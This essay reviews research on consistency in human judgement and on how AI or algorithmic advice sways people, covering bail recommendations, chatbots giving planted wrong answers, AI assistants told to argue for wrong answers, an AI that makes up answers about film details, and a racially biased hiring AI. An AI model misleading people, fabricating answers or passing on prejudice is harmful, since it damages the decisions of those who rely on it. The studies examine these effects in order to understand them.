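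Treating people alike can also conflict with correcting a mistake. Suppose a teacher marks an essay harshly in the morning, then reads a similar essay in the afternoon and sees a merit she had missed in the first. Giving the second essay the same low mark would treat the students alike, but unfairly. She could also be consistent by raising the first mark. When the first decision cannot be reversed, as when a patient has already received the only kidney, the decision-maker has to choose between matching it and deciding well. Repeating a known mistake does nothing for the first person and harms the second, so equality is a weak reason to do it.

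The argument for consistency with past decisions is strongest when a person decides many similar cases, can still revise the earlier decisions, and has no reason to think either of two conflicting decisions is better.

### Decisions without a known correct answer

Goldberg proposed modelling the judge only for situations without reliable records of outcomes. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who assesses callers and only occasionally learns what happened to them. The centre has too few outcomes to fit a formula to, so it can fit one to the psychologist's assessments instead. Goldberg tested the method on patients with known diagnoses only because he needed a way to score it. Camerer likewise argued that people can apply the method blindly when outcome information is missing or vague, and be confident that it improves predictions.

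That confidence is justified only if the person's rule correlates positively with the truth. If Ruth's matching were −0.3 and the other values in her example stayed the same, her judgements would correlate with the truth at −0.17, and those of her perfectly consistent model at −0.21. Removing the noise would make her bad rule slightly more harmful. Nobody can calculate the matching without knowing the outcomes.

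Such a mistake can go unnoticed, as it did in a 1917 study described by Armstrong. Experts rated 500 ears of corn in spring to predict the size of the eventual crop. They largely agreed with one another, and a formula for a typical expert reproduced their ratings closely, yet the formula's predictions had only a small correlation with the actual yield. The experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear. Finding this error required measuring the harvest, because checking the experts against themselves or each other could not have revealed it.

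Some judgements cannot be checked against an outcome. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* that people who label text for computer systems often have no single correct answer, for example when they judge whether a document is relevant to a search. The same may be true of choosing between two patients who need the same kidney. In such cases "error" can at most mean a departure from what the person would decide after careful thought, and the case for self-consistency depends on why that person's view should count.

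### The person's own standards

An algorithm that moves Ruth's judgements towards its own estimate may make her more accurate, but it also replaces her priorities with those of whoever built it. If a system helps her apply her own priorities more consistently, she still decides by her own values, as authenticity requires. Unlike the argument about error, this argument gives a reason to prefer Ruth's weights to equal weights or to Omar's.

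The reason is strongest when the decision is Ruth's to make. If she is choosing an apartment to live in, she may care about the subway as much as she likes, and a formula with equal weights would not reflect her preferences. If she is valuing apartments for a bank, her fondness for the subway is just a source of error unless buyers share it. Dawes's table gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by using a person's own weights in tasks like the second, where the aim is to match the truth. Equal weights raised the correlation with the truth by 0.03 to 0.23.

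A person's past decisions can also differ from their standards. Armstrong describes an interviewer who believes she is judging job skills, although the candidates' height, looks and accent also sway her. A model of her decisions would include these influences, and holding her to it would enforce preferences she might be ashamed of. Past decisions are evidence of what someone values, and the person should be able to reject that evidence.

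Another option is to ask people for their rule. In the ellipse task from Dawes's table, six people trained for eleven days to judge the worth of coloured ellipses, with feedback after every answer. According to Armstrong, formulas based on the weights they said they gave to size, shape and colour were as accurate as formulas inferred from their judgements. Both correlated with the true worth at 0.89, compared with 0.84 for the judgements themselves. With only three cues and so much practice, these people may have understood their own rule unusually well. Still, an advantage of a stated rule is that the person has at least had a chance to think about it.

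### Consistent prejudice

Suppose Ruth values apartments lower in neighbourhoods where many immigrants live. A system that makes her more self-consistent will make her do so every time, whereas her earlier inconsistency spared a few owners. Armstrong makes this point about academic journals. Their reviewers tend to reject surprising findings, so researchers with something new to report should hope that reviewers are unreliable, because then their work may eventually be accepted.

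In the only comparison in Armstrong's review where the model predicted less accurately than people, it may have consistently applied the wrong rule. Interviewers for the Israeli military had predicted how well 26,197 conscripts would do, and researchers compared the predictions with later disciplinary offences such as desertion. The interviewers' ratings correlated with conduct at 0.230 and the models' at 0.216. The interviewers had favoured independent-minded conscripts, although there is little reason to expect independence to prevent disciplinary trouble, and the models applied that preference without exception. The difference in accuracy was small, however, and the interviewers may not have had discipline in mind when they predicted "success".

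Defenders can reply that consistency makes a prejudice easier to find. If Ruth marks down apartments in certain neighbourhoods only some of the time, each markdown looks like an ordinary judgement about one apartment. A formula with a negative weight on those neighbourhoods makes the pattern explicit, so Ruth, her employer or a court can object to it. A mistaken belief can be exposed in the same way. In another study in Armstrong's review, fifteen psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions rose with how suspicious a patient seemed (a correlation of 0.49), but suspiciousness was unrelated to later assaults (−0.03).

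This reply works only if someone examines the rule and has the power to change it. It also fails if the prejudice works through a cue that looks innocent, such as the age of a building in a city where immigrants live mostly in old buildings. A system that nudges Ruth towards her past average without showing her which features her past decisions favoured would entrench the prejudice.

### New facts and changed minds

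Paul Meehl used the term "broken leg" for a fact that a formula leaves out but that should change the prediction. In Armstrong's version, a model recommends betting on a racehorse based on its past results, but anyone at the track can see that the horse has a broken leg. If Ruth notices a crack through a supporting wall, she should ignore what she said about similar apartments.

Self-consistency allows this, since an apartment with a cracked wall is not relevantly similar to a sound one. The danger is a system that records only size and distance and so treats the two as the same. The obvious remedy is to let the person override the system, but someone who treats too many cases as broken legs will bring back the noise. Armstrong wrote in 2001 that no researchers had found the problem to be serious. However, most of the studies he reviewed compared many cases at one point in time, so they were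 poorly suited to detecting what happens when conditions change.

People may also change their standards while the facts stay the same. Averaging their answers, which helps when the answers vary by accident, then works against them. Say Ruth has valued an apartment at $700,000 four times, then decides that she has always given too little credit for natural light and now says $800,000. A system that averages her five answers gives $720,000, which pulls her most of the way back to a view she has just rejected.

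Keswani and colleagues discuss this problem for AI systems that learn moral preferences. They want these systems to follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or wandering attention. A system should give more weight to recent answers if the person has learned something, and smooth out the variation if not. But as their kidney study showed, a person's choices alone may not reveal which has happened.

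### The pull of an earlier answer

Even without a system's help, people adjust later judgements to fit earlier ones. In *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, Luu and Stocker (2018) showed people a cluster of short lines for half a second. Participants first said whether the lines tilted clockwise or counter-clockwise from a reference mark, then turned another line to match the tilt. Their estimates were biased away from the mark, towards the side they had just chosen, and the bias was largest when the tilt was hard to judge.

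Luu and Stocker explain this by proposing that people treat their first answer as a fact and discard every possibility that conflicts with it. Suppose someone thinks, based on the evidence, that the tilt could be anything from 4 degrees counter-clockwise to 8 degrees clockwise, all equally likely. Her best estimate is the midpoint, 2 degrees clockwise. Once she says "clockwise", she considers only the range from 0 to 8 degrees clockwise, and her estimate moves to 4. If the lines really tilt 1 degree counter-clockwise, sticking to her first answer increases her error from 3 degrees to 5.

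In another of their experiments, participants saw a coloured cue that indicated the side in advance, instead of choosing one themselves. They knew the cue was always correct. The bias was very similar, so people seem to rely on their own fallible choice about as much as on information they know to be true. Only about 4 percent of participants' estimates contradicted the side they had chosen or been given, and Luu and Stocker attribute these mostly to pressing the wrong button or misremembering the cue.

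The experiments involved nine people and judgements a few seconds apart, so they cannot establish how a doctor treats a diagnosis made months earlier. Luu and Stocker also acknowledge that their experiments alone may not rule out another explanation, in which the brain gives extra weight to the signals most useful for the first question and then reuses them for the second. However, the bias extends beyond judgements of tilted lines. The dissertation *Self-Consistency In Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) reports it in judgements of number, with both clouds of dots and written numerals.

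The finding suggests that if decision support reminds people of an earlier answer, they may repeat it without thinking again. Ruth may look at her March figure, notice whatever supports it and sincerely reach the same figure. Her answers would then match, but the second would add almost no evidence about her settled view. Luu and Stocker see a benefit in this habit, because it keeps people's judgements coherent when their memory of the evidence fades. That benefit matters less when Ruth can look at the apartment again, so she should judge it afresh before she sees her earlier figure.

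### How to tell a considered change from a lapse

Suppose Ruth values an apartment beside the subway at $800,000 in March and a nearly identical one at $740,000 in September. If the subway line closed in between, or prices fell across the city, her figures do not conflict. If nothing relevant has changed, several tests could help show whether she changed her mind or made a mistake.

A considered change of mind, unlike a lapse, should last and apply to similar cases. If Ruth now cares less about the subway, her figures for other apartments near a station should have fallen too, and she should give a similar figure for this apartment next week without seeing September's.

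With repeated yes-or-no choices, the order of the answers gives some of this information. Suppose someone chooses between the same two patients ten times and picks each patient five times. Only 2 of the 252 possible orders have a single switch, so if the choices were random, this pattern would appear less than 1 percent of the time. It suggests a real shift, although the person may have just grown tired halfway through.

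Someone can test for tiredness and similar causes by checking whether Ruth's answers change with circumstances she would call irrelevant. If her low figures cluster at the end of the day, or just after she has priced a mansion, they are probably lapses, even if she defends them firmly. They are more likely to be considered judgements if they begin on the day she read a report about what buyers want.

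Ruth's own verdict should also count, but it would be better to show her both apartments and both figures without dates, and ask which figure she would keep and why. If she saw the dates, she might defend the latest figure out of pride or the earlier one out of loyalty. Her reason should then predict her answers in new cases. If she says that buyers no longer pay extra for the subway, she should also lower her figure for the next apartment beside a station. A reason that fits only the current case may be one she invented to justify her choice.

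These tests are a proposal and need checking against cases in which researchers know why people changed their answers. A new prejudice may pass them by lasting, spreading to similar cases and coming with a sincere explanation, so a considered change is not always an improvement. The tests may also reject a sound change, because an experienced appraiser may respond to something real that she cannot put into words, as the experts' residual correlations suggest. If Ruth cannot explain her lower figure, someone should compare it with the eventual sale price, where there is one, before treating it as a lapse.

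## How does an algorithm's advice move a person's judgement?

Ruth may be right to move her valuation of an apartment towards a computer's estimate. The computer may have compared the apartment with thousands of sales she knows nothing about, in which case she has learned something and should move. As far as accuracy is concerned, influence is a fault only when people give advice more weight than it deserves as evidence.

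Researchers have proposed several ways that an algorithm's advice can move a person's judgement. It can make it harder to disagree, replace the person's own reasoning, lower the amount of evidence they require, or stop them from admitting that they don't know. People can also make the mistake of ignoring good advice.

### How far a person should move

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the right size for the change:

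odds after the advice = odds before × (chance of this advice if the claim is true ÷ chance of this advice if the claim is false)

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, ran an experiment that allows a rough comparison with this rule. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", which here is whatever produces the advice.) They showed 377 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. An AI then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The AI recommended "over" for about 83 percent of the people who were over 21 and about 30 percent of those who were not.

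Someone who starts at 45 percent has odds of 45 to 55, or 0.82. An "over" recommendation should multiply these odds by 0.83 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.8, which gives odds of 2.3 and a probability of 69 percent. In the experiment, people who started between 40 and 50 percent moved up by about 8 points on average, a third of the 24 points expected under the rule.

The calculation treats the AI's errors as unrelated to the person's own. Both were judging the same photograph, and a teenager who looks 30 may fool both, so it would be reasonable for people to move somewhat less toward the AI's answer. But the participants' caution left them less accurate than they could have been. If any probability on the correct side of 50 percent counts as a right answer, they were right 61.8 percent of the time before the advice and 66.2 percent after it, while the AI was right 76.3 percent of the time. Copying the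 AI every time would have been more accurate than the final answers of 91 percent of the participants.

Half of the participants learned that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time and outperformed most humans, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of the other half, who received no information about its accuracy. When asked afterwards, the informed group estimated the AI's accuracy at 68 percent on average, and the uninformed group at 67 percent.

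People who started out nearly certain behaved differently. When they had put the probability of "over" at 10 percent or less and the AI recommended "over", their average answer rose from 2.5 to 31.8 percent. Bayes' rule would raise an answer of 2.5 percent only to about 7 percent, and one of 10 percent only to about 24. This apparent overreaction may have been a sensible correction. People with an overall accuracy of 62 percent are probably wrong more often than they think when they feel sure, and the AI's disagreement is a reason to suspect that they are wrong this time.

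The same people can therefore move too little toward the advice in one case and too far in another. An average weight of advice, like those in the earlier studies of price and weight estimates, does not show this.

### The recommendation as a default

Advice can also change the negative consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) built an economic model of this effect in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their main example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

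Suppose that releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime is as bad as jailing someone who would not have committed one, and count each mistake as a loss of 1. If q is the probability that the defendant would not commit a crime, releasing him has an expected loss of 1 − q and jailing him has an expected loss of q, so the judge should release him whenever q is above 0.5.

Now suppose an algorithm recommends jail, and overruling it adds 0.2 to the judge's loss, perhaps through paperwork or awkward questions from colleagues. The expected loss from release becomes 1 − q + 0.2, so she releases the defendant only if q is above 0.6. The recommendation affects her decision in two ways. It is evidence that the defendant is dangerous, which q already takes into account, and it makes releasing him more trouble for her. If she puts his chance of behaving at 0.55, she jails him even though she believes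 he would probably behave.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's own version, the judge pays the extra cost only if overruling the algorithm turns out to be a mistake. She then needs this probability of good behaviour before she releases someone against the recommendation:

needed probability = (loss from a wrong release + extra cost) ÷ (loss from a wrong release + loss from a wrong detention + extra cost)

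With losses of 1 and an extra loss of 0.2, this is 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.55. The extra loss would have to be 0.5 to raise it to 0.6.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect such costs. The first is institutional. A judge who errs after overruling the algorithm may face an audit or a newspaper story, while one who errs by following it has an excuse. The second is psychological. People feel losses from a reference point more strongly than gains of the same size, and the recommended action may become that reference point.

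McLaughlin and Spiess prove that penalties of this kind make people follow recommendations more often and make their decisions worse, or at least no better. The harm comes from people setting aside what they know. Suppose a judge working alone is right about 80 percent of defendants and the algorithm about 70 percent, their errors are unrelated, and half of all defendants would behave if released. When she favours release and the algorithm recommends jail, the odds that the defendant would behave are (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7), or 1.7, which is a probability of 0.63. With a flat penalty of 0.2 for departing from the advice, she needs a probability of 0.6, so she still overrules the algorithm and stays right 80 percent of the time. With a penalty of 0.3 she needs 0.65, so she gives way in every disagreement and her accuracy falls to the algorithm's 70 percent. She would have done better with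 no advice, and McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some situations this is true whatever rule the designer uses to decide what the algorithm recommends.

Withholding some advice can help in such a case. Suppose the algorithm's overall accuracy of 70 percent comes from being right 90 percent of the time in clear cases and 50 percent of the time in an equal number of borderline cases. If it makes recommendations only in the clear cases, the judge follows them and is right 90 percent of the time. In the borderline cases she decides alone and is right 80 percent of the time, as before. Her overall accuracy rises to 85 percent. When she receives no recommendation, she also learns that the algorithm's prediction is uncertain.

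A small penalty for wrongly overruling an algorithm may do little damage. In the main example in McLaughlin and Spiess's paper, the judge and the algorithm each see one of two random numbers between 0 and 1, and the defendant offends if the numbers add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the judge alone makes the wrong decision in 25 percent of cases, and a simple recommendation cuts this to 12.5 percent. An extra penalty of 0.5 for mistaken departures from the recommendation, in either direction, raises the error rate only to 13 percent, because it changes her decision only in cases where offending and not offending were almost equally likely. If the penalty is so large that she never disagrees with the recommendation, the error rate returns to 25 percent. The harm defaults do in real courts and hospitals therefore depends on how much people there fear overruling the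 system, which cannot be determined from the model.

### Less reasoning

In the default model, people think as hard as ever and then decide not to risk a disagreement. An algorithm's advice may also lead people to stop thinking. Psychologists often divide thought into fast intuition ("System 1") and slow deliberation ("System 2"). Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a "System 3" for reasoning that an AI does. They distinguish using the AI as a tool, like a calculator, from "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts its answer without checking it.

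They tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants answered seven such questions, and those with access to an AI could open a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

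In the first experiment, participants consulted the AI on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 93 percent of the time if it was correct and 80 percent if it was wrong. The table gives the percentage of questions that participants answered correctly in each experiment.

| Condition | No AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
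| Second experiment, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per question | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The AI columns for the second experiment include only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, whereas the other AI figures also include questions on which participants never opened the chat. This makes the contrast between the second experiment and the others look larger than it is.

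Time pressure made people less accurate with or without the AI, but there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad. They followed the AI's wrong answers 75 percent of the time without a deadline and 72 percent with one. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected the AI's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the control group. Because these participants received both rewards and feedback, the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

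The 80 percent figure overstates how often the AI caused people to answer wrongly. Its wrong answers were the ones people find tempting anyway, and participants without an AI got more than half of the questions wrong, so many who "followed" a faulty answer would have given it unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm, and it also includes people who did not consult the chatbot on a given question.

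Trusting the chatbot may still have been reasonable. Participants did not know that the researchers had sabotaged it, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. Even this AI, which was wrong about half the time, raised average accuracy in the first experiment from 45.8 to roughly 51 percent. If people kept responding to it in the same way, they would do better with it than without it as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time.

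More worryingly, people with access to the AI rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those without it, and their confidence did not fall noticeably when they had received more wrong answers. They therefore had little reason to check the wrong answers they had adopted.

The experiments recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so they cannot show how often people accepted the AI's answer without any reasoning. Some may have read its explanation, worked through it and found it convincing. In a summary for managers, Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports Shaw and Nave's view that the third system is now as influential as intuition and deliberation, but seven trick questions are too narrow a basis for such a general comparison.

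### Learning when to stop trusting

Feedback seems to matter a great deal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and answered again. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded participants in the fifth.

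When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and assistants that had always been wrong 21 percent. Without this feedback, people did not notice that an assistant had misled them four times in a row. The reliable assistants persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the unreliable ones 48 percent, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive.

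These assistants were told to argue for a particular answer, so they were more like a dishonest salesman than a chatbot that sometimes gets things wrong. The method has the advantage of testing real conversations, which were considerably more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. In another of the experiments, participants accepted an AI's view 83 percent of the time and a human advisor's view 65 percent of the time.

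Kovach and colleagues' participants, who received no feedback between rounds, underused an AI that was right three times out of four. Jones and colleagues' participants followed an AI's advice in nearly half of cases, even though it was always wrong. Both results would make sense if people without feedback cannot tell good advisors from bad ones and give all of them a similar, middling amount of trust. But the tasks differed in many other ways. For example, only one of the advisors could argue back.

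### A lower standard of evidence

Two people can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose Ruth and Omar each inspect 200 apartments for hidden damp, and 100 of the apartments have it.

| | Damp apartments flagged | Dry apartments flagged | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 69 | 16 | 153 |
| Omar | 84 | 31 | 153 |

Ruth and Omar are each right about 153 apartments. Ruth misses 31 damp ones and raises 16 false alarms, while Omar misses 16 and raises 31. Omar needs less evidence than Ruth before he reports damp, but he is no better at recognising it.

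Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions of this kind, separates the two abilities with two formulas. H is the share of damp apartments that a person flags, F is the share of dry ones, and Z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve (a share of 50 percent becomes 0, and 84 percent becomes about 1):

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

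Sensitivity measures how well a person tells damp apartments from dry ones, and Ruth and Omar both have a sensitivity of about 1.5. The criterion measures how much evidence a person demands before saying yes. Ruth's is about 0.25 and Omar's is about −0.25, so Ruth demands more.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to study advice. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. Some of the words were meant to mislead. One group worked alone, and a second saw a recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70 percent of the time. A third group saw the recommendation with an explanation, and a fourth saw it with a tool for exploring alternatives. The last group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation.

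Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the effect. People who worked alone had a high criterion, about 1.16, which means they were reluctant to say that a theme was present. The criterion was lower by 0.19 among those who saw a plain recommendation, by 0.21 among those who could also explore alternatives, and by 0.34 among those who also saw an explanation. Among those who explored the evidence without a recommendation, the difference from working alone could have been due to chance.

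Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller describe this as evidence that expertise gives no protection. The participants were all members of the public, so the finding may not extend to professionals such as the forensic analysts in Benk and Miller's opening example.

Calling the shift a "bias" also assumes that the original standard was the right one. People who worked alone were so strict that a shift of 0.2 or 0.3 still left them well on the cautious side. A lower standard means more false accusations in a criminal investigation but fewer missed tumours in cancer screening, so whether the shift was an improvement depends on which mistake is worse.

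The criterion may also have shifted simply because people gave the recommendations some weight. Someone who does so should need less evidence of their own to answer "present" when the AI has said that a theme is present, and more when it has said that there is none. If the AI recommended "present" more often than participants would have chosen it unaided, following some of its recommendations would lower their average criterion. Comparing people's answers after each type of recommendation would test this. In Benk and Miller's results, the two groups who saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, lowered their criterion further in the second half of the session, while people who worked without recommendations did not, which suggests that something else was happening too.

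The recommendation saved time. People who saw it on its own took 29 seconds per decision, compared with 49 seconds for those who explored the evidence without a recommendation.

### Fewer admissions of ignorance

Sometimes the best answer is "I don't know". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still give that answer when an AI is available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always made up an answer.

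In the first experiment, people without an AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult one declined 6 percent. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. When a later experiment showed the advice on screen whether or not people wanted it, the figures were 35 and 1 percent.

People with access to the AI therefore answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the later experiments, when money was not at stake, they answered about 9 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 28 percent for people without the AI. Some must have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for one the AI made up. On a scale of 0 to 100, average confidence was 76 with the AI and 30 without it.

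Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and neither gained nor lost when they declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that these stakes would make people admit ignorance more often, but that the effect would be smaller when an AI was available. In all three experiments, however, the stakes had much the same effect with or without the AI. Where participants saw a reminder of the stakes before each question and could choose whether to consult the AI, the stakes raised the share of declined questions from 32 to 41 percent without the AI and from 2 to 8 percent with it. Participants with money at stake also consulted the AI less often, and they were right more often than participants who had the AI but no stakes.

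People with the AI still lost more money than people without it. In the experiment with the reminders, people without the AI got 27 percent of the questions right and 32 percent wrong and declined the rest, for a loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. People with the AI got 16 percent right and 76 percent wrong, for a loss of about 36 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on the advice cannot have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that. Under these stakes, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent, and someone who has found chatbots reliable on most subjects could reasonably have believed the chance was that high. Participants may have overestimated the chatbot's accuracy rather than lowered their standard for answering. Researchers could distinguish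 these explanations by asking people how likely the AI's answer was to be right, then checking whether they answered even when they put the chance below half. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether admissions of ignorance fall as much when the AI is usually right.

### Teachers and recruiters

Most of these experiments asked ordinary people to solve puzzles, and professionals making familiar decisions might be harder to sway. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In half of the cases four answers were correct, so the student deserved 8 and the proposal was too harsh. In the other half only one was correct, so the student deserved 2 and the proposal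 was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that the proposed grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

When the proposal was too harsh, teachers' grades were an average of 1.38 points away from the fair grade if they believed the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.58 points away, or about 14 percent further, if they believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, region, age and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the proposal was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 points for the colleague and 1.81 for the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

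The label therefore had a small effect, and only in one direction. A larger problem is that teachers who had the answer in front of them still missed the fair grade by well over a point, no matter who had proposed the 5. No group graded the exercise without a proposal, so it is unclear how much of this error the proposal caused. Some teachers may have disagreed that four correct answers out of five are worth exactly 8.

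Goulas and colleagues attribute the result for harsh grades mainly to the AI's apparent competence. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for about 73 percent of the difference between the labels, and their ratings of its responsibility for about 47 percent. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100 percent. The explanation fits poorly with another of their findings, that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague whether the grade was harsh or lenient. The default model suggests another explanation, which the experiment did not test. A teacher who raises a strict grade may fear looking soft, and may fear it more when the grade came from a machine that seems impartial.

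In hiring, people may pass on an algorithm's prejudice. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of which way language models lean on workplace questions, describes an experiment (probably *No Thoughts Just AI*, from 2025) in which people chose between job candidates with the help of a racially biased AI. They picked the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time. Without the AI, they picked candidates from the different groups at equal rates. The 90 percent is a maximum, not an average, but it suggests that a human making the final choice may not filter out a system's bias.

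### Decisions with real consequences

The teachers knew their grades would not affect any student. The largest recent test with real consequences found much less influence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in one admissions round. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, which estimated the applicant's chance of admission from past decisions. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy that gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants, and they chose at random which model's score the officers saw.

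Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the university admitted so few people. Of these applicants, about 4.0 percent got in when officers saw the lower score and about 4.4 percent when they saw the higher one. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from a slight decrease to an increase of about 1.1 percentage points. A rise from 4 to 5 percent would increase an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter. When the two scores differed, they also did so by only about two points on average. Every application carried a score, so the experiment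 could not measure the effect of having scores at all.

Still, other studies of working professionals that Lee and colleagues review also tend to find modest effects. In a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, giving judges a risk assessment before bail hearings made little overall difference to their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac found that after Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, higher scores led to longer sentences. They also found that judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and relied on the scores less over time.

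Bayes' rule would predict part of the contrast with the laboratory. An admissions officer has read the applicant's essays and recommendation letters, which the models used only in part or not at all, so one more number should not change the officer's judgement much. Someone trying to remember the colour of a cartoon turtle has almost no other evidence to weigh against the AI's answer. The form of the advice may matter too. The university's score was a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, while the chatbots in the experiments gave people an answer they could copy.

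Evidence from child protection also counts against a strong version of the default model. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied hotline workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score they saw had been miscalculated, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They evidently knew enough about the families to notice that something was wrong.

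However, people do not always make better decisions when they reject an algorithm's advice. Kentucky introduced a recommended default for bail based on a defendant's risk score. Albright found that judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention.

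## Does the influence last once the advice is gone?

Suppose Ruth has used a program's price estimates to value apartments for a year, and then her office cancels the subscription. She may keep making the program's mistakes, be more or less sure of her own figures than she used to be, or have become worse at valuing apartments without help. These effects can occur separately.

To detect any lasting effects of the advice, researchers need to test people after it has stopped and compare them with similar people who never had it. Otherwise, practice, tiredness or a change in the cases could explain the result. Few studies meet both conditions.

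### Copied errors

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed people grids of dark and light cells that stood for tissue samples. Half the participants learned that a sample was diseased if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the reverse. A simulated AI labelled five out of six samples correctly, but always mislabelled those with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones. People without the AI rarely misjudged these samples.

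In one experiment, 199 people each classified 60 samples, and about half of the people saw the AI's labels. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without the AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the experiment with 243 people, but reversed the AI's error so that it mislabelled samples with 60 percent dark cells. They also warned some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives participants' error rates, in percent, on the samples that the AI always got wrong.

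| Group | First phase | Second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, AI in first phase | 35 | 18 |
| 2023, never had AI | 6 | 5 |
| 2026, AI in first phase, no warning | 35 | 24 |
| 2026, AI in first phase, warning | 32 | 15 |
| 2026, never had AI | 4 | 6 |

In both years, people who had used the AI without a warning kept making its mistakes three to four times as often as people who had never used it. The 2023 experiment also included new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. Former AI users classified 58 percent of these in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 43 percent for the others. The AI may have changed where they drew the line between healthy and diseased samples, much as advice shifted the criterion in Benk and Miller's study.

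A further experiment in 2023 found that working alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. Participants who started alone made errors on 7 percent of the critical samples, then on 37 percent once they had the AI's advice. Those who started with the AI made errors on 37 percent with it and 33 percent after it was removed. About four in five participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

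It is unclear how much the warning helped. Vicente and Matute conclude that it reduced copying, because the warned group in the table did not differ significantly from the group that never had the AI. But it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either. In another of their 2026 experiments, with 198 people, a warning did clearly reduce errors over the task as a whole.

Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased advice can influence people "in the long term". Their experiments cannot establish this, because the second phase immediately followed the first and the whole 2026 task took about 13 minutes.

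### How a small bias grows

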